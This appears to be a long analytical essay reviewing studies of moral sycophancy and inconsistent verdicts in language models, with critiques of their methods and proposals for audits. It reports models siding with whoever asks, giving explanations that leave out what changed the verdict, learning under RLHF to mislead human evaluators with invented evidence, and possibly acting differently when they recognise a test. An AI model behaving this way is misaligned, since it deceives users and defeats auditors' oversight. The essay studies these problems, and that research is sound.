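Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model directly. Most people instead use an app or a website, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters or memory. Klem and Peters (2026) compared these two kinds of access in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They gave 1,000 pairs from ELEPHANT to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These models are much newer than the original 11, though no longer the latest.

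DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in only 43% through its consumer interface. Klem and Peters used the same stories and turned off the model's extended reasoning in both conditions. They started a new conversation for every question, so the model had no record of the other side. The 39-point gap probably comes from something DeepSeek does differently in its consumer product, such as the instructions it adds, since neither the lost details nor random variation can explain it.

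This was an exception in their results. They also scored milder kinds of sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or softening criticism, and the consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. So we can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A rate of moral sycophancy applies to a model in a particular product, and a company could change it overnight by editing the model's instructions.

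### Retelling the story from the same side

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of a role swap by keeping the same narrator and changing only how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* applies this method to 2,939 posts from the same forum. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote up to 11 altered versions of each post, and four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on these versions. The four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

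The stories were altered in three ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers read 100 altered stories and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

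The table shows how often each kind of edit changed a verdict. The noise-floor column shows the share of stories on which a model's verdicts differed when the researchers asked the same question three times. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point-of-view edits | Persuasion edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
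| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

The researchers conclude that flips after surface edits are largely noise, because the 7.5% flip rate lies within the models' self-disagreement range of 4% to 13%. But GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often after surface edits as its own rate of self-disagreement. The comparison also overstates how many flips noise would cause. Self-disagreement counts any split among three runs, while a flip is one new verdict that differs from the majority of three earlier ones. If a model gives its less usual verdict with a small probability *p*, three runs will disagree about 3*p* of the time, but a new verdict will differ from the majority only about *p* of the time. Noise alone should therefore produce flips at only about a third of the rates in the first column, or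 up to two-thirds for stories on which the model is evenly split.

For GPT-4.1, that is less than 3%, compared with the 7.3% observed, so trivial edits seem to have a small effect of their own. This needn't be irrational, since cutting a sentence sometimes removes something that matters.

Changing a story's point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise could explain in any of the four models. In 37.9% of the stories, the verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

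### Why the point of view may carry real information

Suppose a man writes, "She ignored me all evening, so I left without her." He has a stake in the story and may have left out what he said to her at dinner. A sensible judge can put more trust in a stranger's report that she ignored him all evening, even though both accounts describe the same events. A narrator who asks whether he was wrong also shows some doubt about his behaviour, which may count in his favour. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberately the characters seem to have acted, or how socially distant they seem.

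The wording of the question changed too. Some edited stories stayed in the first person, but one narrator's "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?". These edits flipped 21.3% of verdicts without changing the point of view, not far below the 27.3% for third-person retellings, so much of what the researchers attribute to point of view may come from dropping the forum's language. "Am I at fault?" also means something different from "Am I the asshole?", since someone who forgets to collect a friend from the station is at fault but not necessarily an asshole.

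Sycophancy is a poor fit for the direction of the changes. When the story was less personal, verdicts against the narrator and verdicts against the other party both became less common, and models more often blamed everyone or no one. If models had been siding with the narrator, the change should mainly have reduced their support for the narrator. A relevant cue and a slightly different question explain the pattern better. Verdicts were also easiest to flip when a model had originally blamed everyone or no one, which suggests that many flips occurred where the model had no firm view.

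### When self-defence backfires

The persuasion edits also test for sycophancy, because some of them show what the narrator would like to hear. In one story, a man knows that caffeine makes his girlfriend anxious. When she asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he tries to nudge her into changing her mind, and she feels judged. He ends by asking whether he is the asshole, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him.

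Across all the stories, lines of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a sycophantic model would have sided with him more often. A model might reasonably treat the man's confidence as relevant, since someone who has upset his girlfriend and regrets nothing seems less considerate than someone who wonders whether he went too far.

The models' reasons are more suspicious. DeepSeek V3's explanation was that he had tried to influence her decision "rather than respecting her autonomy". But he had tried to influence her in the original story too, so if respect for autonomy had settled the verdict, it should have counted against him both times. The explanation also leaves out the sentence that changed, which is what we would expect from rationalization.

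One story can't show that the new sentence caused the verdict and that the explanation concealed it. This story was already borderline, and the verdict on it flipped 26 times during the experiment. A researcher would have to give both versions to the same model many times and compare the reasons as well as the verdicts.

### Asking for the verdict in another way

The researchers also kept the stories fixed and changed how they asked for a verdict. Normally the model gave its verdict, then explained it. In one variation it explained first, and in another the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate text that developers use to set a model's behaviour. On a sample of 1,200 stories, the verdicts under these ways of asking agreed only 67.6% of the time.

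*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* presents how the question is asked as the largest source of flips. The comparison with the other edits isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers tested this on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. Blaming the other party, by far the most stable verdict, made up 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection but only about a quarter of the sample. The sample therefore had a larger share of borderline stories, which produce more flips whatever the researchers change.

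Four models designed to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still flipped their verdicts 19.4% of the time on the same sample. Where researchers could read the chain of thought, they looked for places where the model rechecked its conclusion. The verdict stayed the same across every way of asking for 37.9% of the stories that prompted rechecking each time, compared with 76.2% of the stories that never did. Hard cases seem to produce both the rechecking and the instability, so rechecking probably isn't the cause.

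In a final variation, the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge it. This is closest to what an ordinary user would type. The share of answers blaming the narrator dropped from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. GPT-4.1-mini sorted these free-form answers into verdicts, which is difficult. Two human annotators agreed on the exact verdict in only 66.1% of a test set. But they agreed in 88.7% of it on whether the narrator was to blame, so the fall in blame is probably real.

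Sycophancy fits these changes much better than it fits those in the retold stories. Across all the variations in how the question was asked, verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times, and in the other direction only 395 times. Noise would have produced more balanced numbers. Tact could explain part of the difference, since a friend who avoids saying "you were wrong" may still think it.

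### Contradictions within one moral theory

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) checked language models for contradictions within a single moral theory. They were trying to exclude a defense people sometimes give for a changed verdict, that two theories conflict. They wrote four scenarios and worded each one nine ways, three each in the language of deontology, utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism) and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then compared answers about the same scenario and theory to find contradictions.

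The reported contradiction rates range from zero to 78%. The highest comes from one scenario under deontology, in which you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. Each of the three models gave three answers, which makes three pairs per model, and seven of the nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

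Even that figure is hard to interpret, because changing the wording often changes the question. One question is whether it is morally correct to lie to the mother, and another is whether it is correct to tell her the truth. In one utilitarian wording of a library scenario, funding small rural branches would do more good than adding convenience for city users. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should respond differently to those two claims.

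The translation into logic can also create conflicts. In the worked example about the mother, one of a Llama model's answers is that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. The other is that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on the long-term consequences. Most readers would probably think these answers mean much the same thing, but Nokhiz and colleagues count them as inconsistent because one is about what the verdict depends on and the other is about an obligation to weigh things.

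For the main results, the researchers also didn't check how often models give conflicting answers when the same prompt is repeated, so we can't tell how many of the conflicts are noise. Relevant cues and the translation method could also explain many of them, so I don't think the 78% is strong evidence about whether models have stable values.

### The user's profession

A model may also respond to who is asking, even when the user expresses no opinion. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested this in 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The user mentioned one of 20 professions, such as judge, teacher or casino pit boss, and talked about work for four messages without saying anything about morality. The user then asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how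 wrong one of ten acts seemed, such as killing, deceiving or breaking the law.

The researchers repeated every combination of model, profession and act 30 times to separate the effect of the profession from ordinary variation between runs. In GPT-4.1-mini, average ratings differed between the harshest and most lenient professions by 36.2 points for breaking the law and 36.8 for depriving someone of pleasure. Gemini's largest gap was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. The profession accounted for 62% of the variation in GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of law-breaking and 31% of the variation in Gemini's, so noise clearly doesn't explain the differences. Ratings for killing had much less room to vary, and Gemini's averaged 99.5 regardless of the asker's profession.

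Some of the differences suggest that the models adjusted their verdicts to match opinions they inferred from the user's job, which would be a subtle form of sycophancy. For example, GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly when talking to a casino pit boss, and rated breaking the law much more leniently when talking to a community organiser.

But "breaking the law" is also vague. It may suggest fraud after a conversation about casinos and a sit-in after one about community organising, and those acts differ in how wrong they are. Fourie and colleagues could separate the two explanations by asking about a specific act, such as stealing a coat from a shop. If the ratings still varied with the user's job, vagueness couldn't be the reason.

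The study had no neutral condition, because in early trials the models attributed a profession to the user even after a generic conversation. The ratings differed by profession, but we can't tell which professions moved the model away from the rating it would otherwise give. The models also gave only a number, with no stated value to compare it with. Both models are small and did not reason before answering, and newer or larger ones may behave differently.

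### Paired requests about politics

Developers also use matched cases to check whether their models favour one political side. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested two of its own models and four competitors on 1,350 pairs of requests about contested topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Anthropic reported that its models treated both sides even-handedly in 94% and 95% of pairs. Among the competitors, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97% and Llama 4 lowest at 66%. These models have since been superseded, and the test would be better if someone other than the developer had designed and graded it.

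A low score could reflect political favouritism, but it could also mean that the evidence on some topics is stronger for one side, which would be a relevant difference. A high score is evidence that a model doesn't consistently help one side more than the other, but it isn't evidence against moral sycophancy, because a model that agreed with every user would also treat both sides equally. That model would do well on Anthropic's test but badly on the role swap in ELEPHANT, because it would side with both the daughter and her mother, who can't both be right.

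## Do fluent models hide inconsistency better than people do?

In the ELEPHANT study, GPT-4o cleared both the daughter and the mother in separate answers. Neither answer contained any sign of the other, so only someone who saw both could tell that the verdicts were inconsistent.

How well an inconsistency is hidden depends on who is looking. A user who reads one answer can judge only its wording, while an auditor puts matched cases to the same model in separate sessions and compares the verdicts. A model can hide an inconsistency from users without intending to deceive them, by writing answers that give them no reason for suspicion.

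A single answer from a person can hide just as much. If the manager explains to a colleague why the friend's lateness doesn't matter, the colleague can't tell from the explanation how the manager treated the rival. Models hide inconsistency better than people only if their explanations make readers less suspicious or their inconsistencies are harder to find when someone looks.

### How readers rate moral advice

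Readers tend to like moral reasoning written by models. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the study, raters also slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary people.

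These ratings don't measure hidden inconsistency. The raters judged how good each piece of advice was, so a model that gave opposite advice on two matched dilemmas could have scored well on both. GPT-4o earned high ratings but was inconsistent on ELEPHANT, where it cleared both parties in 40% of the quarrels. Nobody has given Appiah that test, so we can't say that he is more consistent.

Some of the appeal of models' moral writing may come from its style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above people's on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. A reply to the study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that university undergraduates wrote the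 human evaluations, and attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style. To guard against this problem, the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate before asking it for advice.

Recognizing a model's style doesn't expose its inconsistencies either. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that when Aharoni and colleagues later asked participants which evaluations came from a computer, the participants guessed better than chance. But a reader who knows that a chatbot wrote the advice may still not know what it would have told the other party.

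### When the adviser agrees with you

Cheng, who led the ELEPHANT study, also tested how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* quotes one example, in which someone asks whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

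Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the narrator in 51% of forum posts that the researchers had selected because readers blamed the narrator. The human figure for these posts is zero only because of that selection.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made sycophantic or critical. The table compares people who got approval with people who got criticism.

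| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

No group received a neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of each gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and the table doesn't show how much approval alone affected them.

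Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, people who thought their adviser more objective were also more swayed by its approval. This is the closest research on users comes to hidden inconsistency, because a model that sides with whoever is asking is far from impartial. But Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the model would have said the same to the other person, so we don't know how many suspected it wouldn't.

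In the second experiment, an AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much it influenced them. So if models do hide inconsistency better than people do, the reason is probably what they write or how often they take the user's side, rather than any special trust in machines.

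In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which suggests a clue that users could look for. If the daughter gets a reply that never considers how her mother might see the quarrel, she has some reason to wonder what the model would have told her mother.

### Training a model to win approval

Developers may unintentionally make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that the program scores highly. If a persuasive but wrong answer can fool raters, the training rewards the model for being persuasive.

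Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions with known answers. They used two sources of feedback to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 9 percentage points but barely improved the answers.

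The clearest evidence comes from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one kind of feedback, evaluators accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. With the other, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. With the first kind of feedback, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. A small programming model trained on an automatic stand-in for human checks also became better at getting faulty programs past student programmers.

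The evaluators' comments suggested that the first model did it by picking out favourable evidence, inventing some, and making arguments that were internally consistent but untrue. A user who checks whether an answer is consistent would miss errors of the last kind. Likewise, a model can apply one standard throughout an answer and a different standard to the next person.

Both models are tiny by today's standards, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The questions were also factual, so Wen and colleagues could use an answer key to count the wrong answers that people accepted. Moral questions usually lack an answer key. Matched cases partly make up for this, since two verdicts can conflict even when nobody knows which is wrong.

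### More claims than a reader can check

Newer and much larger models are very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader.

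In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but the models beat them by another 4.6 points. The models were still more persuasive after the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them.

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims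 accounted for 75%.

People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. This doesn't measure hidden inconsistency, because each persuader argued for a set position and nobody compared matched cases. But if people rarely notice false claims, they will probably do no better at noticing inconsistency across matched cases, because readers can question a false claim in front of them but never see the conversation with the other case.

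Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. But a short-lived effect can still influence what someone does, since a person who asks a chatbot whether to apologize may act on the answer the same evening.

According to these studies, people rate a model's reasons highly, mistake its agreement for objectivity, and can't check its claims as fast as it makes them. A model's explanation would therefore probably leave a reader less suspicious than an ordinary person's would, but none of the studies tested this by asking people to spot an inconsistency.

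### What an auditor can do with a model

An auditor can test a model by comparing its answers across many runs, without trusting its explanation. Suppose a model blames the narrator in 60% of runs when a man tells the story, and in 40% when a woman tells the same story. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs about 95 runs of each version. A program can collect these 190 answers in minutes, and no run affects the others. An auditor couldn't ask a manager about the same late employee 190 times. Even when asked only twice, a person may repeat their first answer, as the students who judged both Chip and Tyrone did. Professional philosophers' verdicts also depend on which case they see first.

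In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same reworded dilemmas to people and to four models, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One wording is "Do you leave the call to help?" and the other is "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Answering No to both is inconsistent, because the first No means staying and the second means leaving.

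A judge's answers may reflect a preference for inaction, which some people would defend as a moral view, or a preference for the word "No", which nobody would. Comparing the two wordings separates these preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "Yes" to leaving in 30% of runs.

- If it only prefers inaction, it should say Yes to staying in the other 70%, so that both wordings have it leaving 30% of the time.
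- If it says Yes to staying in only 40% of runs, it leaves 30% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other. The 30-point gap comes from the wording.

In the first study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), researchers gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative American sample. The models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, and they tended to answer No, which people as a group did not. Both tendencies persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and compared the models with 474 new participants. They also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where the human participants showed neither.

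This is the best evidence that models can be more inconsistent than people on the same questions, but it compares a crowd with a few individual models. If half the people lean toward Yes and half toward No, the crowd's average will show no leaning, even though each person is inconsistent. Averaging repeated answers from one model doesn't cancel out its leaning in this way. The results therefore show that people don't share a preference for No, but individuals may still have one. A shared leaning matters more for advice, because everyone who asks a popular model would get answers that lean the same way.

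All four models are now old, and newer ones may not lean toward No. But one of the four was GPT-4o, whose advice readers had preferred to Appiah's. Maier told Dolan that a model's answers can "superficially appear compelling" even when the advice is no sounder. He concluded that developers can't rely on people's ratings to find such biases and should test for inconsistent answers instead.

The last Cheung study suggests that training plays a part. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without post-training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version researchers trained on data from psychology experiments. This fits the concern that training for approval makes models worse in ways raters don't see. But the factual comparisons by Arcuschin and colleagues showed that such training can't explain every leaning toward one answer.

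### Memory and the recognition of tests

An auditor's advantage depends on each session starting afresh, which a chatbot's memory feature can prevent. If the daughter's account of the quarrel is in the model's memory when an auditor enters the mother's version, the model can make its second verdict match its first. The two verdicts would then agree but depend on which story came first, like the students' answers about Chip and Tyrone.

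An auditor can avoid this by switching memory off or opening a new account for each question, but that leaves the product unaudited for users who keep memory on. The difference may matter, as Klem and Peters found with DeepSeek's consumer version. A better audit would also test many accounts with realistic histories and give half of them the mother's story first.

Memory could also hide an inconsistency from the user most likely to find it. Suppose the daughter becomes suspicious and asks the chatbot to judge the quarrel from her mother's side. Because it remembers their earlier conversation, the chatbot may repeat its first verdict and seem consistent. But if her mother asked from her own user account, the chatbot might still tell her that she did nothing wrong.

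Models might also treat a question differently if it looks like a test. This could happen because the scenario resembles published tests in the training data, or because the wording is too tidy for a real person's message. Suppose a model flips on 30% of ordinary pairs, but on only 10%, its noise floor, when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the auditor's pairs, the measured flip rate will be

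0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

The auditor would report only half of the inconsistency beyond noise. If the model recognized every pair, the auditor would find none of this inconsistency, even though it would remain in ordinary use.

As with the insider-trading scenario, a consistent result alone doesn't show whether a model recognized the test or applies one standard everywhere. To help distinguish the two, the auditor could compare flip rates on published pairs with those on less recognizable pairs, some newly written to match the published ones in difficulty and others taken from real users' messages with their permission. If the model rarely flips on the published pairs but often flips on the others, the published results overstate its consistency. The auditor can also check the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but a model can leave out what influenced its answer, so the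 absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't recognize the test.

People recognize tests too. Psychologists can disguise a question once or twice, but a participant who has seen through one disguise will be on guard for the next. If a model keeps no memory between trials, an auditor can try a thousand disguised versions of a question without the earlier ones affecting its later answers.

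Auditors can catch inconsistency more easily in today's models than in people, provided they test the product people use with questions like the ones users ask. Users can also run a rough check themselves. Anyone who has asked a chatbot about a quarrel can turn memory off, open a new session, and tell the story as the other person would. A changed verdict wouldn't prove that the model is inconsistent, since the user may tell the other side badly, but even this rough check isn't possible with a friend who has already heard one version.

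### An experiment on readers

No study seems to have compared how well readers detect matched inconsistencies in justifications written by people and by models. Two studies come close. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT gave conflicting moral advice that still influenced people, but it doesn't compare ChatGPT with human advisers who contradict themselves. In *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two old GPT-3.5 models gave verdicts and written justifications for the same moral dilemmas. Another 153 participants read the answers, but their task was to guess whether a person or an AI had written them.

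A direct comparison could use similar materials with a different question.

1. **Write the pairs.** Researchers write pairs of quarrels. In half of the pairs, only the names or the parties' roles change. In the other half, a fact changes that would justify a different verdict. Independent readers confirm which pairs match.
2. **Collect the justifications.** People and models judge both quarrels in each pair and explain their verdicts. Models do so in separate sessions. People wait several weeks between the two and judge many other quarrels in the meantime, to make the first answer harder to remember.
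3. **Choose what to show.** From both kinds of author, the researchers keep equal numbers of matched pairs on which the author flipped, and of unmatched pairs on which the author changed the verdict for a good reason.
4. **Ask the readers.** Some readers see one justification and estimate whether the author would apply the same standard to the other quarrel. Others see both and say whether the author did. Nobody is told who wrote what.

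The readers who see both need the unmatched pairs, because otherwise they could score perfectly by calling every change of verdict inconsistent. Including these pairs means they have to decide whether the justifications explain the change, and a fluent writer might hide an inconsistency by making a trivial difference sound important.

The detection rate is the share of real inconsistencies that readers catch. The false-alarm rate is how often they accuse an author who had a good reason. These invented results show why both are necessary.

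| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| Models | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |

Readers tell consistent pairs from inconsistent ones about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. The last column shows this with *d*′, a standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart. It equals *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, and zero means that people are guessing. If models hid inconsistency better, *d*′ would be lower for them. Readers miss more of the models' inconsistencies because they are less willing to call a model inconsistent, and for the same reason they wrongly call its consistent pairs inconsistent less often.

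Length should vary as well. Half the justifications could have a limit of 60 words, close to what the debaters wrote, and the rest no limit. If models had the lower *d*′ only when there was no limit, length would be the likely cause, and developers could address it by shortening the answers. If the difference remained at 60 words, it would have to come from something else in how models write.

Readers who see only one justification will probably have a *d*′ close to zero for both kinds of author, since one answer contains so little evidence about the other. Any score well above zero would be useful, because it would mean the text contains clues that users could learn to look for, such as the missing point of view in the sycophantic replies.

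## What does the test miss, and what happens when models are trained to be consistent?

A judge can also pass a matched-case test by sincerely applying a bad principle. Suppose the manager gives a written warning to anyone who arrives a minute late, friends included, and would accept one for the same lateness. Swapping the names won't change the verdict. The manager isn't rationalizing, because the principle determines the verdict, but the principle may still be bad.

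### Hare's fanatic

Hare knew his role swap had this weakness. In his example of the unpaid debt, the creditor B might believe that debtors deserve a hard time and care more about that ideal than about staying out of jail himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare conceded in 1963 that such a person, whom he called a fanatic, can escape the argument. His main example in *Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare, 1963) was the fanatical fascist. A fascist who sincerely thinks his own children should suffer if they turned out to belong to the race he hates would pass any role swap.

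Few people are that committed, but anyone can claim to be when the swap will never happen. Hare's argument is also weaker when applied to a language model. B hesitates because he might go to jail, but a model judging a stranger's debt has no debts of its own, so it can affirm a harsh principle without risking anything.

From 1972 Hare tried to answer the fanatic. He treated an ideal as one more preference, which counts only by how many people's preferences it would satisfy and how strong those preferences are. The fascist would then have to weigh his wish for a pure nation against his victims' wish to live, and theirs would almost certainly outweigh his. Many philosophers doubted this step, because it seems to derive a version of utilitarianism from the meaning of the word "ought". Without this step, a consistency test provides no argument against a fanatic, or against someone like George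 Fitzhugh, who was willing to defend slavery for white workers too.

### Exceptions, refusals and shared blind spots

A judge with a rationalized value can pass the test by writing the exception into the principle, as in "results matter, unless the person being judged wants the judge's job". This rule is universal in Hare's sense because it names nobody, but its exception may be narrow enough to apply only to the judge's rival.

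Similarly, a developer could add a line to a model's guidelines telling it to give the benefit of the doubt to whoever tells the story. Clearing both the daughter and her mother would then follow from the model's stated value. The exception would at least be explicit, so critics could ask whether it is a good one.

A judge can also pass the test by answering "it depends" to both halves of every pair, which gives a flip rate of zero. Some cases deserve that answer, so a tester also needs cases that don't. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind showed a small Gemma model four sample answers before each question. Its verdicts then depended much less on the order of the options. But it also called 32 of 587 dilemmas irresolvable although people largely agree about them, compared with 5 when it saw no samples. When the researchers picked the samples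 at random, the number rose to 103. Testers should therefore report both a judge's flip rate and how many clear cases it declined to decide.

A bias that the testers share is harder to catch, because they change only the features they consider irrelevant. Uhlmann and colleagues could vary race because most students agreed that it shouldn't count. If most people wrongly believed that some feature mattered, researchers relying on the same survey wouldn't vary it, so they wouldn't write the pair of cases that exposed the mistake. The Germantown petitioners ruled out colour and descent as reasons for treating people differently but didn't mention sex, which the women of Seneca Falls raised 160 years later.

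Models can also share blind spots with their testers, especially when a model grades itself. The DeepMind researchers measured how often their model accepted the user's framing, meaning that it answered within a question's assumptions without challenging them. The untrained model graded its own replies and found this in 5.2% of them, while a larger Gemma model found it in 54.3% of the same replies. The researchers didn't check either grader against people, so the true rate is unknown, but a tester who relied on the first grader would have seen hardly any problem.

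### Consistent and wrong

Even a judge who passed every possible pair could be wrong about all of them, just as a detective novel can be free of contradictions and still be fiction. This is the usual objection to the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. In ethics it applies to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their verdicts on cases until the two agree. Someone who starts with prejudiced intuitions can reach that agreement and still be prejudiced. *Richard Hare* notes that Hare refused to rely on moral intuitions even after this kind of adjustment.

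The reply is that inconsistency is still informative, because at least one of two conflicting verdicts on matched cases needs revision. We can also work out how many verdicts must be wrong. Let *f* be the flip rate and *w* the share of pairs in which both verdicts are wrong. When every case is either acceptable or not, a flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, so the share of all verdicts that are wrong is

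*e* = *f*/2 + *w*.

The hypothetical judge of workplace stories flipped on 30% of pairs. If the stories matched, at least 15% of that judge's verdicts were wrong. But a judge who never flipped could still have any error rate, because *w* could be anything from zero to 100%.

The formula also shows what could happen when someone trains a judge to be consistent. Suppose *w* is 10%, so 25% of the verdicts are wrong at first, and training removes every flip.

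- If each flipped pair settles on the right verdict, the error rate falls to 10%.
- If each settles on the wrong one, it rises to 40%.
- If half settle each way, it stays at 25%, and the judge is now perfectly consistent and exactly as wrong as before.

### A model rewarded for good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped that a model trained to argue well about moral questions would also judge them better. They trained the small Gemma model in four steps.

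1. A larger Gemma model found 185 dilemmas in four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and restated the conflicting duties as logical formulas. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas.
2. The small model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism. It did this for five theories.
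3. The same model compared every pair of arguments for quality, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The researchers adjusted the model so that it became more likely to write arguments like the winners.

The model judged arguments reasonably well. On pairs of arguments that people had rated, it agreed with their preference 78.5% of the time, excluding the third of pairs on which it had no stable preference. But the training did not reward correct verdicts, or giving the same verdict on two matched cases.

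The researchers then tested the model on questions from outside the training. The first row of the table comes from 680 ambiguous dilemmas. The next two come from 1,391 posts in ELEPHANT, where moral sycophancy means judging both parties to be not at fault when each tells the story. The last row comes from 709 classic fables, and for each one the model had to choose the right moral from five options.

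| | Before training | After training | No training, four chosen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
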